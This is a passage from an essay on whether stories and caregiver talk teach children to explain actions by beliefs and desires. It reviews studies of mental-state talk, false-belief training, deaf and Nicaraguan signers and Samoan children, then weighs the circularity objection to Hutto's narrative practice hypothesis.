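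When researchers tested children from the same project at age ten, the mothers' early talk no longer predicted how well the children understood minds, once the researchers controlled for the children's earlier language and understanding. This is weaker evidence against a benefit from the talk than it may seem, because if the talk had helped the children by age four, controlling for differences at that age would also remove most of the benefit.

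Sehlstedt, Hansson and Hjelmquist (2024) raise more doubt in *The longitudinal relations between mental state talk and theory of mind*. They used the same kind of picture task with 80 Swedish families, recording one parent's talk when the child was two and again at three. They tested the children at three and four, and tested 32 of them at five before the pandemic stopped the study. The easiest of the test's four steps was recognising that someone else may like a different food, and the last was recognising that someone else may be wrong about what is in a box.

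Sehlstedt and colleagues found that children scored higher on understanding of minds at four if words such as "think" and "know" had made up a larger share of their parent's talk a year earlier. The correlation was 0.26, so the parent's talk accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. But children whose parents had used a larger share of these words when the children were two scored lower at three, with a correlation of −0.23. Of the 54 correlations the team calculated between parents' talk and children's scores, five were statistically significant, and two of those five were negative. Chance alone would produce two or three significant correlations. More elaborate models, which allowed for the child's language, the number of siblings and the parents' education, gave similarly mixed results. The team concludes that parents' talk is associated with children's understanding of minds,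 but these results are weak evidence for this.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, are a better guide than any single sample of this size. As Sehlstedt and colleagues report, Devine and Hughes found a consistent link between parents' mental-state talk and children's false-belief scores, though it varied in strength and was sometimes small. Tompkins and colleagues found that words for thinking and knowing had an advantage over words for feelings and desires, but only when parents used them with infants and toddlers. That timing is a slight problem for Hutto, who expects the important conversations to happen once children are old enough to follow a plot.

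How mothers talk about thinking may matter more than how often they mention it. In *Mind what mother says*, Slaughter and colleagues (2007) gave mothers wordless storybooks to narrate. In a group of 30 children with an average age of three years nine months, those who did better on theory-of-mind tasks had mothers who explained what characters were thinking, gave causes for it or contrasted one character's thoughts with another's, as in "She's looking in the shed because she thinks the dog is there". Simple mentions of thinking, such as "She's thinking", had no clear link to children's scores. The same pattern appeared in 24 children who were almost a year older.

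Of the correlational findings, this one fits the narrative practice hypothesis best, because the useful talk connects a thought with something else. But Slaughter and colleagues tested the children at about the same time as they recorded the mothers, and a mother may explain more to a child who can follow. The 2025 review describes an earlier study that avoids this difficulty. Children whose families talked more about feelings and causes during home observations at 33 months understood minds better at 40 months.

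### Training experiments

Randomly choosing which children get extra practice can rule out most differences between families as explanations for the results. Slaughter and the theory theorist Alison Gopnik reported one of the first experiments of this kind in *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996). They gave preschoolers two weeks of practice on questions about mental states and told them whether their answers were right. Some children practised on beliefs, while others practised only on desires and perceptions. Both groups improved on false-belief tasks more than children who had practised on questions about number.

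Slaughter and Gopnik concluded that a child's ideas of belief, desire and perception form a connected theory, so that progress with one brings progress with the others. The result also shows that children can get better at false-belief tasks without hearing stories of the sort Hutto describes. He could reply that the experimenters' feedback served the same function as a parent's correction of a child's answer about Little Red Riding Hood, and the experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right.

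Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), in *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, tested which part of such training helps. In three sessions with three-year-olds, they used objects that look like something else and sentences that contain a complement clause, such as "it's a book" in "She thinks it's a book". English and German speakers use such sentences to say whose idea something is, and the whole sentence can be true when the clause inside it is false.

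| What the children experienced | Did false-belief scores improve? |
|---|---|
| Misleading objects with hardly any talk | No |
| Misleading objects, with talk about what each seemed to be and what it really was | Yes |
| Complement clauses without misleading objects | Yes |
| Misleading objects, with both the talk and the complement clauses | Yes, the most |

The children therefore needed someone to talk about how appearances can mislead, because seeing it was not enough. The talk in the second row worked without words such as "think" or "know", which suggests that children can learn from an exchange that moves between two ways of seeing a thing, whatever vocabulary the adult uses.

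In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues found problems in this experiment and four similar ones. All five used complement clauses in the test questions, as in "What did you think was in the box?", so children trained on such sentences may have improved only because they understood the question better. Lohmann and Tomasello's supposedly clause-free conversations also seem to have included "Let's hear what he says" 16 times. In another experiment, children meant to be learning complement clauses heard only two genuine ones.

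Thomsen and colleagues then ran a trial without these faults. They randomly assigned 76 English three-year-olds to three groups, and every child did the same activities over about three weeks. In one activity, a puppet mistook a banana-shaped bar of soap for a banana. In another, a doll called Matthew looked for his socks under the coffee table and found them in the piano. The groups differed only in the sentences they heard. One group heard simple statements such as "That's a tiger", another "I think that that's a tiger", and the third "He thinks that that's a tiger". None of the false-belief questions before or after the training contained a complement clause.

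The average score rose only from 1.97 to 2.29 out of five. Children who heard "I think" sentences improved significantly more than those who heard simple statements, but the advantage depended on how well they already handled complement clauses, which the researchers had measured on a scale from 0 to 32. Their statistical model gives roughly:

*advantage per question = 0.35 − 0.03 × score on the complement-clause test*

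For a child who scored 0 on that test, this comes to between one and two extra correct answers out of five. For the average child, who scored about 10, the advantage is close to zero. The researchers describe their results as strong support for an effect of complement clauses, but in the model the effect appears mainly in children who had barely begun to use them.

"He thinks" sentences, the usual kind in stories, did not do significantly better than simple statements. They also did not do significantly worse than "I think" sentences, so the trial does not support the priority Hutto gives to first-hand accounts.

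### Stories or the conversation about them?

None of these experiments tested storybooks as such. In a trial that Veronica Ornaghi, Jens Brockmeier and Ilaria Grazzani published in 2011, two groups of preschoolers listened to the same stories, which contained many mental-state words. One group then played language games and had conversations that encouraged them to use those words. These activities evidently added to the effect of the stories, since after two months four-year-olds in that group had improved more on false-belief tasks than those who had only listened, and three-year-olds had improved more in understanding emotions.

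Most other trials combine stories with discussion. Grazzani (2024), in *Promoting theory of mind and emotion understanding in preschool settings*, randomly divided 34 preschoolers into two groups. Once a week for eight weeks, one group listened to stories or watched videos and discussed what the characters, and the children themselves, thought and felt. The other group drew pictures or played. This design can test the combined activities, but it can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the discussion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Worse Theory of Mind in Only-Children Compared to Children With Siblings*, used animations that taught verbs for thinking and knowing, and reported improvement among Chinese children who had previously failed false-belief tasks. Only 28 children took part, 13 of them in the trained group.

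Conversations about stories also help older children. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour*, a review of school programmes, describes a trial in which primary-school teachers led four sessions for 72 children aged eight and nine. The children who discussed the thoughts and feelings of characters in short stories improved 0.79 standard deviations more than a comparison group and were still ahead two months later. In a similar trial with 91 children aged nine and ten, the comparison group discussed physical events instead. The children who talked about minds still made more progress, so the benefit did not come merely from talking with an adult.

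Meta-analyses show that training works, but their estimates of the benefit vary widely. A 2016 meta-analysis of 45 experiments with 1,529 children found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.89), which would put the average trained child ahead of about 77% of untrained children. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success* also covers adults and relies on far fewer trials. Its estimate for three- to five-year-olds is 2.51 standard deviations, but the interval is 0.48 to 4.53, so the true benefit could be small or implausibly large. For autistic children and adolescents, a meta-analysis of 11 randomised trials, based on a search up to March 2025, found a smaller average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations, with an interval that only just excludes zero.

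These averages mix training with stories, puppets, misleading objects and grammar, so they can't show that the stories cause the improvement. The trials that compared types of training favour conversation in which an adult draws attention to different points of view. Complement clauses seem to help some children follow such conversation. Stories give people something to discuss, but children in the experiments by Slaughter and Gopnik and by Lohmann and Tomasello improved without them. This is close to Tollefsen's suspicion that the benefit comes from the caregiver rather than the book.

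### Asking children why

Hutto's objection that passing a false-belief task doesn't show a grasp of reasons applies to nearly all of these studies. Thomsen and colleagues' trial asked children to remember their own mistaken belief or predict someone else's. The four steps of the Swedish test covered desires, beliefs and knowledge separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection, that false-belief tests don't show how often children use their understanding of false beliefs or what else they can do with it.

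The objection is correct, but it also removes most of Hutto's evidence. The training experiments mainly show that conversation helps children develop a basic grasp of belief, which his hypothesis presupposes rather than explains. Many psychologists who reject his view of stories agree that language matters at that stage. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that practice with stories improves the explanations children give.

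In a 2004 experiment by Joan Peskin and Janet Astington, adults read picture books to 48 kindergarten children for four weeks. Half the children heard stories rewritten to include many words such as "think" and "know", and the other half heard the same stories without the added words. The first group used more such words when they told stories themselves, but it was the other group that improved at explaining the actions of a character with a false belief. Peskin and Astington suggested that these children learned more because they had to work out for themselves what the characters were thinking.

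If that is right, Tollefsen's observation that children's books leave reasons implicit counts less against Hutto than it first appears. A story could teach children about reasons because it leaves some for them to supply. The result fits less well with Hutto's analysis of "Little Red Riding Hood", in which the child picks up the pattern from sentences that state both the belief and the desire. But this is a single small experiment, and since both groups heard stories, it can't show whether stories work better than other conversation.

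Researchers already have suitable tests for older children. In one of the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994, a boy dislikes his aunt's new hat but tells her it is lovely, and the child has to say why. *What is on your mind?* (2020) describes a collection of 11,311 written answers to these stories and to questions about silent film clips, from children aged 7 to 14. The team rated the answers by hand and used them to train scoring software. A good answer may still be incomplete by Hutto's standard. "He didn't want to hurt her feelings" states the boy's desire, but the listener has to infer his belief that the truth would hurt her, just as the friend's explanation at the party gave only a belief. To test the hypothesis, researchers could ask a follow-up question about the missing belief or desire.

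Children also explain actions unprompted, in their own stories. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) draws on 619 made-up stories that 442 Dutch children aged 4 to 12 told, mostly to other children. Van Dijk points out that a story lets a child show why characters do things, which laboratory tasks often leave unclear. In one story, a girl goes home from the zoo alone while her brother is still there, sitting on a monkey, and then asks where he is. The child telling the story knows where the brother is, but gives the girl a question that makes sense only if she doesn't.

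Van Dijk rated how developed the characters' minds were in one story from each child. The highest ratings went to characters whose thoughts, wishes or intentions the child stated, and these characters tended to appear in stories with richer vocabulary and more complex grammar. Part of this link may be automatic, because verbs such as "think" and "want" can raise a character's rating and also count as features of the language. Van Dijk replies that the grammar usually used with these verbs also occurs with many others. The finding can't show whether storytelling teaches children about minds or only lets them use what they already know.

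The ratings also missed some of what the children understood. Van Dijk looked more closely at 90 stories and found that even the word "see" could imply a good deal about characters' minds. When a character doing something forbidden "is seen", the listener understands that someone now knows what the character wanted to hide. The rating scheme counted this only as perception because the child had not stated the wish or the knowledge.

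## Deaf signers, Samoan children and others who hear different talk

Unlike the Dutch children who made up stories for one another, most deaf children don't grow up sharing a language with their families. At least 90% of them have hearing parents, few of whom sign fluently, so the children miss many of the conversations in which parents explain why a cousin is sulking or why the girl in the book went into the woods. Other children hear plenty of talk, but in a culture where adults seldom comment on what people think. If Hutto is right about how children learn to give reasons, both groups should acquire the skill later or in a different form.

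The strength of this prediction depends on how Hutto states the hypothesis. According to a summary of his 2008 book, children acquire the skill *only* by engaging with stories about people who act for reasons. One person who had learned it without such stories would refute that version. The weaker claim that stories are the normal route predicts only a general tendency, which some theory theorists would also expect, since talk about minds is good evidence for a child who is building a theory. A delay is harder to explain for someone who thinks the concept of belief is innate, but they can reply that it affects what children show on a test (performance) and not what they understand (competence).

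### Deaf children of signing and hearing parents

Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, compared two groups of deaf British children aged four to eight. The native signers had learned British Sign Language at home from deaf parents. The late signers had hearing parents and had learned to sign mainly outside the family. To keep language out of the test as far as possible, the researchers used pictures. In one, a boy is fishing and reeds hide the end of his line. The child lifted a flap, saw that he had hooked an old boot, and then chose one of four small pictures to go in his thought bubble. The right answer was a fish. Each child did two such tasks:

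| Group | Children | Average age | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf native signers | 19 | 5 years 11 months | 1.42 |
| Deaf late signers | 32 | 6 years 10 months | 0.34 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 20 | 4 years 4 months | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 20 | 3 years 7 months | 0.35 |

The late signers did no better than hearing children three years younger. They were also behind the native signers in sign-language grammar for their age, so Woolfe and colleagues compared 12 children from each group with similar grammar scores. The gap widened, with the native signers scoring 1.58 and the late signers 0.17. In a follow-up with 39 of the deaf children, the two groups did about equally well at sorting cards by a rule that kept changing. All of them also passed a test in which the experimenter photographed a doll in a bath, moved it to a bed, and asked which scene the developing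 photograph would show. The late signers' difficulty with out-of-date beliefs therefore did not extend to out-of-date pictures.

Woolfe and colleagues attribute the difference to early conversation. Their study can't show whether stories matter more than the jokes, quarrels and gossip that late signers also miss, and their grammar test didn't directly cover the complement clauses used in the training experiments. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, both vocabulary and a grasp of these clauses predicted how well language-delayed deaf children did, even on tasks designed to use as few words as possible. This suggests that language helps children develop an understanding of false belief, not just follow the question. But the grammar can't be enough, because, as Woolfe and colleagues point out, hearing three-year-olds can answer questions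 about "He pretends that his puppy is outside" and do badly with "He thinks that his puppy is outside".

Early signing does not always bring an advantage. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which a small group of native signers did no better than the others on harder tests, such as those of understanding sarcasm. However, the test was probably written, so the scores may partly reflect reading ability.

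### A new sign language in Nicaragua

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a school in Managua brought together deaf children who had no language in common, and they began to create one. This first cohort had no fluent signers to learn from. A second cohort arrived later, learned from the first and developed the language further. Both cohorts had started signing before the age of six, but the second had more signs for mental states.

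Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, followed adolescent and adult users of the language for two years. Scientific American describes their main test, a picture story much like Maxi's. Signers chose the last picture, in which a boy looks for a toy either where he last saw it or in its new place. Participants also described videos of people acting on beliefs or desires. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few mental-state signs and did not show an understanding of false belief. The second cohort, although younger, used more of these signs and passed the test more often. Signers whose language developed over the two years also got better at the false-belief test.

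Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning a language drives this understanding beyond what social experience does. That fits Hutto's view that interaction can't teach people everything about reasons. Their study also shows that the change can come well after childhood. But someone who learns signs for "think" and "know" can also gossip, argue and tell stories better, so we can't tell which of these helped.

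Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four deaf Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who had never learned a shared language. Such people, called homesigners, communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invented. Gagne and Coppola also tested six signers from the first cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling for comparison. All the participants could tell what a person on the other side of a card was looking at.

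In the false-belief test, each participant chose the plate with the most cookies and then discovered that the cookies were ceramic. The participant won a little money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. A similar task used a matchbox with a key inside.

| Group | Passed with the cookies | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
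| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners had led fairly ordinary social lives, so their results suggest that decades of watching and dealing with people don't teach someone to pass a false-belief test. The Spanish speakers' results are harder to explain, because these speakers had heard a full language since birth. It is hard to believe that adults who have talked with their neighbours all their lives don't know that a stranger can be fooled. Perhaps people learn to handle this sort of puzzle at school, in which case failing it is poor evidence that anyone, including a homesigner, lacks the concept of false belief.

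In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl (2006) gave the fishing task and others like it to 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39 in Bluefields, Nicaragua. Ten of the 11 who had begun learning the sign language by age ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who had started later. The participants also retold a wordless cartoon in which a Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and struggles over whether to keep it. Fluent signers mentioned eight mental states for this story. The early learners averaged 6.6 and the late learners 5.6, a difference small enough to be chance.

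Five of the eight people who failed the false-belief test still mentioned six or seven of these mental states. The eight mostly left out that the woman didn't know she had lost the money and that a beggar later tricked Mr Koumal. Someone can evidently tell a story full of desires, doubts and decisions and still have trouble with ignorance and deception. Storytelling is closer to Hutto's subject than a thought bubble is, but Morgan and Kegl counted the mental states without checking whether the signers explained what Mr Koumal did by combining a belief with a desire.

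### Samoan children and the minds of others

People in many Pacific societies say that it is impossible, or at least very hard, to know what someone else thinks or feels. Mayer and Träuble (2013), in *Synchrony in the onset of mental state understanding across cultures*, tested more than 300 children in Samoa, one of these societies. Andreas Mayer's dissertation, *Opacity of other minds, empathy and ‘mindreading’ in Samoa* (2012), gives the details. One child hid a toy insect under one of three cups and left the room. A classmate then moved it and had to say where the first child would look. The right cup was chosen by 31% of five-year-olds, 55% of eight-year-olds and 68% of those aged 12 to 14.

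*Synchrony in the onset of mental state reasoning* (Callaghan and colleagues, 2005) had reported that children pass the false-belief test at about five in Samoa, as in Canada, India, Peru and Thailand. The Samoan group included only 18 five-year-olds, of whom 13 passed. Mayer also worried about the wording, because the Samoan verb *su'e* can mean either "look for" or "find", and a child who took it to mean "find" would be right to name the toy's real location. He therefore asked 55 other children which cup their classmate would touch first. Half of the seven- and eight-year-olds still failed, while 17 of 18 German children aged four to six passed the same test. The verb's ambiguity therefore can't explain the delay, but this doesn't show that the children lacked the concept of belief.

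Mayer doesn't blame the delay on the saying that minds can't be known. On the Micronesian island of Yap, where people say much the same thing, 22 of 26 five-year-olds passed a false-belief test. Samoans do guess at one another's thoughts, and they have a word, *loto*, for a person's private inner life. The anthropologist Alessandro Duranti suggests that people avoid speculating aloud because they might be blamed if they were wrong. Rank matters too. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs observed that Samoan caregivers rarely guess at what a small child is trying to say, whereas a child who receives an order has to work out what the adult wants. *Folk Psychology in Cross-Cultural Context* (2025) argues that Samoan society functions without any belief-desire practices, which is hard to reconcile with Mayer's account.

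Samoan adults usually give children orders, so Mayer built a test around orders, later published in Mayer and Träuble's *The weird world of cross-cultural false-belief research* (2015). Two boxes held a red pencil and a black one. While Mayer was out of the room, an assistant swapped the pencils. Mayer came back, pointed to a box, said he wanted to write with the colour inside it, and left again. The assistant then asked the child which pencil Mayer really wanted. Fifteen of 20 German children chose the one in the other box, but only four of 21 Samoan children of similar age did. In another version Mayer watched the swap, so he wanted the pencil in the box he pointed to. All 20 German children got this right, but six of 19 Samoan children got it wrong, although nobody had a false belief. Some of them may not have understood the game.

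The German children's behaviour shows that performance can fall far short of competence. When Mayer returned and told them to hand over the pencil, only one child gave him the pencil he wanted. The others gave him the one in the box he was pointing to, even though most had just shown that they knew he was mistaken.

### Which ideas come first

Differences in timing are not confined to Samoa. Barrett, Broesch and colleagues (2013), in *Early false-belief understanding in traditional non-Western societies*, report that the age at which children begin to pass tests with a spoken or pointed answer ranges from four to seven across societies. Children also acquire some of the ideas in a different order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, 80% of more than 500 preschoolers in the USA, Canada, Australia and Germany grasped five ideas in this sequence:

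1. people can want different things;
2. people can believe different things;
3. someone may not know something that is true;
4. someone may believe something false;
5. someone may hide a feeling.

Chinese and Iranian preschoolers usually understand that people can lack knowledge before they understand that people can hold different beliefs, which reverses the second and third steps. *Development and use of theory of mind in social and cultural context* (Selcuk, Gonultas and Ekerim-Akbulut, 2023) reviews the usual explanation, that parents in these countries value agreement and gaining knowledge, and so expose children to fewer differences of opinion.

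Evidence from Turkey makes a simple contrast between cultures less convincing. In one Turkish study, 62% of children followed the Chinese and Iranian order, compared with 75 to 85% in China and Iran. Children in crowded households were more likely to understand differences of belief first, even though researchers associate such households with more traditional values. So were children in institutions, who spent a lot of time with other children. Selcuk and colleagues suggest that both groups heard more people disagree. Better-off Turkish children also tend to pass false-belief tests at about four, while poorer children are at risk of delay. Poorer parents may talk less about minds, but their children also have fewer books, more stress and sometimes worse nutrition.

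These findings fit the idea that children learn about minds partly from the talk around them. But the tasks used in these studies, like the Swedish test, don't require a child to combine a belief with a desire.

### Fiebich on two kinds of narrative

In *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology*, Fiebich (2016) asks what stories contribute to such differences. Fiebich distinguishes mentalistic narratives, which mention what people think or feel, from behavioural-contextual ones, which describe what someone does in a particular social situation. Looking at the same picture book, an American mother might say that the bear is sad, and a Chinese mother that he has tears on his face. Mentalistic narratives are more common in Western cultures, and their use is associated with differences in how false-belief understanding develops. Yet Fiebich concludes that these narratives don't play the key role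 in that development. To pass false-belief tests, children need words for mental states and a change in their concepts, which theory theory probably explains. However, Fiebich prefers Hutto's account for the varied and ambiguous behaviour people meet in everyday life.

Hutto can accept much of this, because he presupposes a basic grasp of belief. He can accept the deaf studies too, since they show that access to language matters for understanding false belief but don't isolate any effect of stories. But if he presupposes that grasp, he can't count children passing false-belief tests late in Samoa or Hong Kong as support for his hypothesis.

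How people explain actions is better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people in some parts of the world rely heavily on situations, character traits or supernatural causes, and that children in several non-Western cultures use the belief-desire pattern less readily. Hutto's hypothesis predicts this if the stories those children hear follow a different pattern. However, a man who says that his brother left "because our uncle arrived" may know what his brother believed and wanted, but find it too obvious to mention. In *Making sense of folk psychological practices*, Kalis, Christensen and Langelaan (2025) argue that philosophers need anthropologists' detailed descriptions of ordinary life to understand what such explanations are for. Duranti's suggestion about blame is a good example of what a false-belief score could not have revealed.

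Even within one culture, people don't apply what they know about minds equally to everyone. Selcuk and colleagues describe a study in which Turkish children aged 9 to 13 understood Turkish characters in the Strange Stories better than Syrian or northern European ones. Children who could explain a white lie by a Turkish character already had the concepts they needed to explain one by a Syrian. Hutto could say that they had heard too few stories about Syrians to apply those concepts as well. But children who were more prejudiced against Syrians were also less likely to attribute mental states to the Syrian characters, so unfamiliarity may be only part of the explanation.

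## How a child can follow a story about reasons before understanding reasons

The Turkish children who struggled with Syrian characters already knew how to give reasons, so a new story about a Syrian could build on that knowledge. A three-year-old hearing "Little Red Riding Hood" for the first time has less to build on. Critics argue that she therefore can't learn about reasons from the story:

1. A child learns from a story only if she can understand it.
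2. To understand a story about people who act for reasons, she must already understand reasons.
3. So such stories can't be where she first learns to understand reasons.

If this is right, the narrative practice hypothesis fails however many stories children hear.

### Critics who have raised the objection

Janet Astington raised a version of this problem in 1990, well before Hutto proposed the hypothesis. As Gallagher and Hutto report, she borrowed the psychologist Jerome Bruner's phrase "landscape of consciousness" for what the characters know, think and feel, as opposed to what they do. Astington argued that readers need access to this landscape to understand a narrative, and need a theory of mind to gain that access. Some psychologists who study reading take a similar view. *Children's understanding of Aesop's fables* gives the example of a fox who flatters a crow because he wants her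 cheese. To follow the trick, the reader has to grasp what both animals want and see that one of them may be mistaken.

In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob argue that understanding and enjoying a story like "Little Red Riding Hood", Hutto's own example, already requires mindreading, the ability to ascribe intentions, desires and beliefs. Their main target is an article by Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, who compared learning to understand minds with learning to read. Strickland and Jacob reply that a pupil can learn from a teacher only by recognising that the teacher means to tell her something, which already involves reading the teacher's mind, so no teaching could give a child this ability in the first place. This argument would also rule out acquiring the ability from the conversations around stories.

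### The wolf in grandmother's bed

Suppose a father tells his three-year-old daughter that the girl sees the wolf in the bed and thinks he is her grandmother. The daughter could understand this more or less fully:

| What she makes of the scene | What she needs in order to do so |
|---|---|
| The girl goes up to the bed, and there is a wolf in it | A grasp of what people do and of what is dangerous |
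| The girl has mistaken the wolf for her grandmother | The idea that someone can be wrong about something |
| The girl goes up to the bed because she thinks her grandmother is there and wants to make her feel better | An understanding of how beliefs and desires combine |

The second premise is true only of the last row. A daughter who has reached the second row could learn the rest from her father if he explains why the girl went up to the bed. The story then shows her what happens when the belief changes. The girl still wants her grandmother to feel better, but she runs once she recognises the wolf.

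Some children seem to follow stories in this partial way. Sanefuji and Haryu (2018), in *Preschoolers’ Development of Theory of Mind*, asked 110 Japanese children, aged three to six, to put sets of three pictures in order. In one story, a boy is happy to see a cake, his mother eats it while he is getting a fork, and he turns back and is surprised. The experimenter placed the first picture, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Four-year-olds did better than chance on such stories, but only 7 of the 28 passed a false-belief task, in which they had to say that a puppet would expect to find bandages in a bandage box that held a toy horse.

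Five months later, Sanefuji and Haryu repeated the false-belief task with 50 of the children who had failed it. Those who had done well on the stories about surprised people were now more likely to pass. Doing well on stories about falling objects or everyday routines made no clear difference. But the children who had done well on the surprise stories were also about half a year older on average. Sanefuji and Haryu found no significant effect of age, though with so few children they could easily have missed one.

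The children could have followed the story without thinking about the boy's mind, by keeping track of the cake, which is on the table, then in his mother's mouth, then gone. This too would count against the second premise, because they would be following a story that depends on a mistake without understanding the mistake. The three-year-olds did not do reliably better than chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence that a child as young as the daughter could do this.

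Sanefuji and Haryu suggest that a story is easier than a false-belief task because it shows what the character does, so the child only has to make sense of the action, not predict it. They cite a 1989 experiment by Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman, in which children who had wrongly predicted what a character would do could still explain the action by the character's false belief. This helps Hutto, because when adults ask about a story, they usually ask why someone did something.

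Children still misunderstand Little Red Riding Hood's scene at the bed after they can pass false-belief tasks. Bradmetz and Schneider (1999), in *Is Little Red Riding Hood afraid of her grandmother?*, ran five experiments with 254 children aged three to eight. Most of those who passed the standard task gave contradictory answers about what a mistaken person believed and felt. Harris, de Rosnay and Ronfard (2014), in *The mysterious emotional life of Little Red Riding Hood*, describe four- and five-year-olds who accept that the girl expects to find only her grandmother, but still say she is afraid. Children make this mistake more often as the character gets closer to the surprise.

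So a child can enjoy the tale for years without fully understanding the girl's state of mind, which is more evidence against the second premise. But this also suggests that stories teach slowly, since many children have presumably heard something similar to the version Hutto quotes, in which the girl becomes frightened only when she realises that she is looking at a wolf. Bradmetz and Schneider think children become consistent at seven or eight because they can process more information by then, which is a different explanation from practice with stories.

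### Learning one piece at a time

Hutto's main reply to the circularity objection is that children already have a basic grasp of desire and belief when stories begin to show them how the two combine. This reply works only if a child can understand belief without understanding how it combines with desire. Many theory theorists deny that this is possible, because they think "believe" and "want" get their meanings from the principles that connect them. On that view, anyone who understands "believe" already knows most of what Hutto says stories teach.

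Hutto answers that children understand desire before belief, and both before reasons, so understanding desire and belief can't depend on understanding reasons. A theory theorist could say that a two-year-old's idea of wanting is simpler than an adult's. Hutto partly agrees, since he thinks children greatly extend their understanding of beliefs and desires when they learn how these work together. But his reply only requires that the simpler ideas let the child follow part of the story.

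A child can also start with the early picture books Hutto mentions, which show things like a sad face or a boy kicking a ball and contain no reasons. Gallagher and Hutto think the social abilities of infancy are enough to follow these books. They mention that 18-month-olds who see an adult struggle with a toy will pick it up and show the adult how to work it. A child who can do that can probably also follow a story in which a bear tries to reach some honey.

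Gallagher and Hutto disagree with Astington and cite a 1990 experiment by Feldman, Bruner and colleagues. One group of adults received a story that mentioned what the characters were thinking, and another received the same story without the mental words. The two groups retold the events almost identically and summed up the story in similar ways. Gallagher and Hutto infer that people can understand a narrative without the "landscape of consciousness", the part concerned with the characters' mental lives. But these were adults, who could have worked out the missing thoughts for themselves. Their comparison with Shakespeare is more convincing, since people seeing one of his plays for the first time often follow the main events without knowing why the characters act as they do.

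*Social cognition, mindreading and narratives* (Paolucci, 2019) offers a different way out of the circle by proposing that children know the pattern of a story before they can talk. Following the semiotician Algirdas Greimas, Paolucci finds four steps in every narrative. Someone takes on a task, gains the means to do it, does it, and is then judged. Paolucci sees this pattern in babies of seven or eight months who respond to their mothers' movements and get a smile as a reward. At around nine months, babies start to fake crying to get what they want, which Paolucci thinks teaches them that other people can believe what isn't true.

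This could help explain how a child follows the girl's errand, from the woodcutter's news to the basket and the walk through the woods, but it explains less about the scene at the bed. A baby may cry for a toy because crying has worked before, without realizing that her mother now believes something false.

Adults can supply much of what the child is missing. If the daughter asks why the girl doesn't run away at once, her father can say that she doesn't know it's a wolf. His help supports Tollefsen's view that the caregiver does the teaching. It doesn't support the charge of circularity, because a child can learn from a story she needs help to follow. The circularity objection therefore fails against Hutto's central claim that stories teach children how beliefs and desires combine.

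### Where the idea of belief comes from

The objection is stronger for belief. To reach the second row of the table, the daughter needs the idea that the girl could be wrong, and the narrative practice hypothesis presupposes this idea. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in a comment on Strickland and Jacob's essay, asks how anyone could learn it. He imagines a creature that can represent that a cat is on the mat, but not that Leila believes it is there. He says that teaching this creature about beliefs is hardly more plausible than teaching colours to an animal that sees only in black and white.

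Hutto thinks children acquire the concept of belief as they master language. He thinks they first hear about beliefs in conversations about why people act as they do, and that they probably learn to use that-clauses this way. According to Tollefsen, this view aligns Hutto with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that thinking about thoughts requires language. Hutto and Gallagher add that the conversations must involve conflicting points of view. Taking on other characters' roles in pretend play partly prepares children for such conversations.

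The that-clause offers a partial answer to Sperber. A child who can already say "Grandmother is in the bed" only has to put those words after "she thinks that" to say what the girl thinks. An animal that can't see colours has nothing similar to draw on.

But the same words can also follow "she pretends that" or "she hopes that", so the child still has to learn what makes thinking different. The three-year-olds who coped with "pretends that" but not with "thinks that" had apparently not learned this. The obvious difference is in how people act. A girl who thinks her grandmother is in the bed will go up to comfort her if she wants to, while a girl who is only pretending knows that the bed is empty. If children must understand this difference to understand belief, they need some idea of how beliefs and desires lead to action, which stories are supposed to teach them later.

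Hutto can avoid this smaller circle if children first recognise beliefs in some other way. His rule from the yoghurt example, that people believe what they sincerely say, would let them do so. In many versions of the tale, the girl calls the wolf "Grandmother", so a child could conclude that the girl thinks he is her grandmother. The rule itself already involves belief, because speaking sincerely means saying what one believes. But a child could begin by taking everyone at their word and learn about jokes and lies later. The child would then have a simple idea of belief that didn't depend on reasons.

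This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. In Lohmann and Tomasello's study, conversations about misleading objects helped children even without that-clauses, which fits Hutto's suggestion about conflicting points of view better than his suggestion about grammar. A third possibility is that the concept grows out of a practical ability to deal with misinformed people, as Moll and colleagues think. The daughter would need more than that ability at the bedside scene, where she can't help the girl and can only judge that the girl is wrong.

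Strickland and Jacob would say that all these accounts start too late, because learning a language already requires mindreading. Babies respond specially to direct gaze and to the way adults talk to them, and young children learn words partly by working out what a speaker intends. Heyes replies in the same discussion that children may be able to learn from teaching, and even learn language, before they can read minds. She admits that her account relies on bootstrapping, which "from a distance" looks "an awful lot like circularity".

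A baby can notice that her mother is showing her something without thinking about her mother's beliefs, so whether she is mindreading depends on what counts as mindreading. Strickland and Jacob object that we usually can't understand reaching for a thing as an attempt to get it unless the person reaching has a belief about where it is. But if a baby and her father can both see the cup he is reaching for, she can rely on where the cup actually is. She has to think about his belief only when he is wrong about where the cup is.

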